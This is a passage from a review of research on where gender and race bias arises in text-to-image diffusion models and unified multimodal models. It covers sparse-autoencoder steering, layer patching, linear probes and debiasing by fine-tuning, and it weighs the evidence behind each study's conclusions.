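Changing a model's activations is a stronger test than comparing them. The difficulty is that a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it alters more than gender. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, dealt with this by using a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list s, in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds the original:

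s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make ĥ as close as possible to h. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, called a feature.

The team applied this to the narrowest layer of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion and in P2, a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt. They used a classifier to find the features with the most influence on gender, age or race, then strengthened or weakened them. The scores below measure distance from equal shares, so 0 is perfectly balanced.

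| Model | Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race | 0.558 | 0.401 |
| P2 | Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| P2 | Age | 0.592 | 0.401 |
| P2 | Race | 0.718 | 0.447 |

A gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of 90 to 10, and 0.046 to a split of 53 to 47. Some features were easy to recognise, such as short hair or a moustache. A feature for faces seen from the side affected both gender and age. The choice of features mattered, since adjusting P2's most active units instead lowered its gender score only to 0.190.

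P2, a diffusion model that takes no text input, generated roughly three men for every seven women. A diffusion model can therefore produce a gender imbalance without a text encoder.

The Stable Diffusion results show that the features control gender, but not that the bias starts in them. The prompt influences the U-Net's activations, so a gender feature there may only pass on bias from CLIP.

### Diffusion transformers

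In a U-Net, the picture takes information from the text embeddings, but the text embeddings don't change in response. In the transformers behind FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, text and picture go through the layers together and each can alter the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, looked for the layers that matter most for gender and race:

1. They generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race.
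2. They repeated the first run, but at one layer replaced the picture's activations with those from the second run.
3. They measured how closely the result resembled the second picture.

Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. The team then learned small adjustments to the picture's activations at those layers and compared them with methods that change the text embedding. The score in the table is twice the share of the less common gender, so 0 means that all the people have the same gender and 1 means an even split.

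| Change | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.113 |
| Removing gender from the text embedding | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| Adding a chosen gender to the text embedding | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| Adjusting the picture's activations at the selected layers | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| The same at random layers | Not reported | 0.430 |

Chen and colleagues argue that text and picture reinforce each other's bias, rather than bias only passing from text to picture. Their best evidence is that adjusting only the picture's activations also moved the text's activations away from the stereotype. Their evidence that particular layers matter most is weaker, since random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement in Stable Diffusion 3. The search for these layers also used prompts that state a gender, so it found where a word such as "female" takes effect. Different layers may determine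 the gender when the prompt doesn't specify one.

Researchers can also steer a model's output from the text side. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) shifts gender and race in FLUX.1-dev images by changing only the single CLIP embedding that summarises the prompt, and describes this as sufficient. If researchers can shift the same model's output from either side, success on one side is poor evidence that the bias started there.

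### Six unified models

Bias is harder to locate in unified multimodal models, because one language model handles both the prompt and the picture. Liu and colleagues tested six of them with 50 prompts about occupations, generating 160 pictures for each. Their gender score is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0.90 means a split of 95 to 5. For race, they averaged the differences between all pairs of four groups. The maximum race score is 0.5, when everyone belongs to one group.

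| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| VILA-U | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Janus | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Show-o | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| TokenFlow | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.42 |

All six unified models had a larger gender skew than Stable Diffusion, and their race scores were close to the maximum. Their training data also differ from Stable Diffusion's, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from being a unified model.

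### Linear probes and the audit of VILA-U

The team then examined VILA-U, an autoregressive model. Its developers had jointly trained a vision encoder, which turns images into tokens, and a decoder, which turns the language model's image tokens into pixels.

To test the encoder, they used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. For a list of activations e, it computes

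score = w · e + b

and predicts, for example, "woman" if the score is above zero and "man" otherwise. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, then check the predictions on new ones. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about gender in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. It can also detect information that the network never uses, or rely on something that accompanies gender, such as hair length. Its main limitation is that it measures whether women and men are distinguishable, not how often the model would draw each. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) trained gender classifiers on the middle layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but used them as a tool to search for prompts that bring out a bias.

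Liu's team trained their probe on VILA-U's embeddings of a balanced set of FairFace photographs. They describe its accuracy as high but give no figure. They infer that the encoder distinguishes the groups and that the decoder, which reverses it, should too. They add that a prompt such as "Asian professor" almost always produces an Asian person, and conclude that the encoder is an unlikely source of the bias.

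The second observation is better evidence than the probe, because an encoder could separate women from men perfectly while its decoder still made unclear faces look male. A direct test would be to convert a balanced set of photographs into tokens and back, then count the people whose apparent gender changed.

For the language model, the team compared the image tokens it produced for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those for the same prompt plus a gender or race. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

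JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. By this measure, the tokens for the neutral prompt were closest to those for the group the model drew most often. For example, when the prompt "firefighter" produced mostly men, its tokens resembled those for "male firefighter". Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

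The paper reports no divergence values, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is also almost inevitable, because the decoder builds each picture from its tokens, and pictures of men will normally come from tokens that resemble those for other pictures of men. The test does establish that the skew is present before the decoder runs. But "language model" here means the network that produces image tokens, which has learned from pictures and captions as well as from text, so bias there could still come entirely from image-text pairs.

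### Balanced preference training

The team next tried to remove the bias by tuning VILA-U. They used FLUX.1-dev to make 10,000 pictures for each of six groups (men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Indian people) and paired them with prompts that mentioned neither gender nor race. After ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, they added a penalty for preferring one group:

L = log[1 + (σ(log OR) − ½)²]

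OR is the model's odds of generating a picture of a woman divided by its odds of generating one of a man for the same prompt, and σ(log OR) equals OR / (1 + OR). When the odds are equal, σ(log OR) is ½ and the penalty is zero. When the odds are nine times higher for one gender, σ(log OR) is 0.9 if that gender is women and 0.1 if it is men, and the penalty is about 0.15 in both cases.

| Version of VILA-U | Gender score | Race score |
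|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Prompt asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned to recognise groups in pictures | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned to generate balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The same, then balanced preference training | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For the tuned versions, each column shows the model tuned for that attribute. Almost all of the improvement came from the balanced pictures. The preference penalty lowered the gender score by only another 0.02 and raised the race score by 0.03, although it improved a measure of picture quality and variety. Tuning for gender left the race score at about 0.5. As with the earlier fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, a successful correction is weak evidence about the original cause.

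Training VILA-U to recognise gender and race in images barely changed the images it generated. The team also found that Janus often declined to name an occupation's gender in words but still generated skewed images. They suggest that understanding and generation may have separate mechanisms. However, Janus may have learned to decline such questions while keeping the underlying association. The question also came with a blank image, which may have affected the answers. In one test in *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), adding a blank image reversed the direction of the gender bias in four models, including a version of Janus.

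### Does the text side carry the skew?

More recent work suggests that text and pictures in unified models share some of their bias. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Janus-Pro and BAGEL. They subtracted a model's activations for "female CEO" from those for "male CEO", and did the same for other occupations. If gender were independent of occupation, the difference would point in the same direction for every occupation. In Janus-Pro, it deviated from the average direction by about 30 degrees, and this held for gender, race and age in both text and pictures. They combined these deviations into a few shared directions and removed those directions from the model's weights.

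On the fairness scale that Chen's team used, Janus-Pro's pictures improved from 0.25 to 0.37 for gender, meaning the less common gender rose from about 12% to 18%. Gender skew in its descriptions of pictures fell from 0.22 to 0.12, while the difference between genders in its written answers hardly changed, from 0.16 to 0.15. These results give Lin and colleagues some evidence of a shared component, but most of the skew in the pictures remained. Their main tests also did not try removing random directions, the kind of control that weakened the case for special layers in *FairFlow*.

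Pictures can add bias, at least when a model takes them as input. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) gave 23 multimodal models matching questions in text and in pictures, and fairness was 0.291 lower on average with pictures.

Some of the skew lies in how both diffusion and multimodal models process text, but neither family separates text processing from image generation cleanly enough to measure it there. Early Stable Diffusion models come closest, with a separate text encoder that is skewed toward men. In diffusion transformers, text and image representations influence each other, and in unified models the same network processes both.

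Many newer diffusion models also use a language model as their text encoder, usually with a system prompt, a fixed instruction from the developer on how to interpret the user's prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical* turned the encoder's representations of neutral prompts back into text, which often contained gendered terms. The people described in this text matched those in the images 64% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without a chance level. For gender alone, two unrelated sources that were each 80% male would agree 68% of the time. Removing the system prompt reduced the gendered terms considerably but lowered Qwen-Image's average bias score only from 0.902 to 0.890, so most of the skew must have another source.

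### Text that never accompanied a picture

Even knowing exactly where a model stores its bias would not show which training data caused it. This matters especially for unified models. *Query-Kontext* (2025) distinguishes between models that learn to understand and generate pictures together from an early stage and models that join an existing vision-language model to a diffusion generator. Models of the second kind, and any others built from a finished language model, start with a network that had already been trained on a great deal of text without pictures.

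Suppose this text usually refers to firefighters as "he". The model's representation of "firefighter" then resembles its representation of "man" before it has learned to draw anything. Even if its developers then train it on image-text pairs in which half the firefighters are women, it might still draw more men. The small diffusion model trained on balanced pictures of nurses seems to have followed its biased word embeddings in a similar way.

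The image-text pairs would still be necessary, since a model cannot learn from text alone how to draw a firefighter. The model would learn from the pairs what men and women look like, while the text could influence which of them it draws. An audit of the pairs would then show no imbalance, and balancing them would not remove the skew.

The text encoder in early Stable Diffusion models, CLIP, learned from image-text pairs, so its bias can come from web pictures and captions even if LAION was not the source. A language model's bias can come from text without accompanying pictures, such as books, news and web pages. The explanation based on image-text pairs is therefore weaker than it is for early Stable Diffusion when applied to unified models or to diffusion models that use a language model as their encoder, even though much of the text may also come from the web.

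Liu's experiments do not settle how much the training text contributes to the bias. Teaching VILA-U to recognise women in pictures leaves its associations between occupations and pronouns largely unchanged, so the small effect on the images it generates is not evidence against a textual source. A direct test would train two language models of the same design, one on ordinary text and one on text with the genders in sentences about occupations swapped at random, and then train both to generate images using the same image-text pairs. If the two models generated equally many male firefighters, the text would be an unlikely source of the skew. No published study seems to have run this test.
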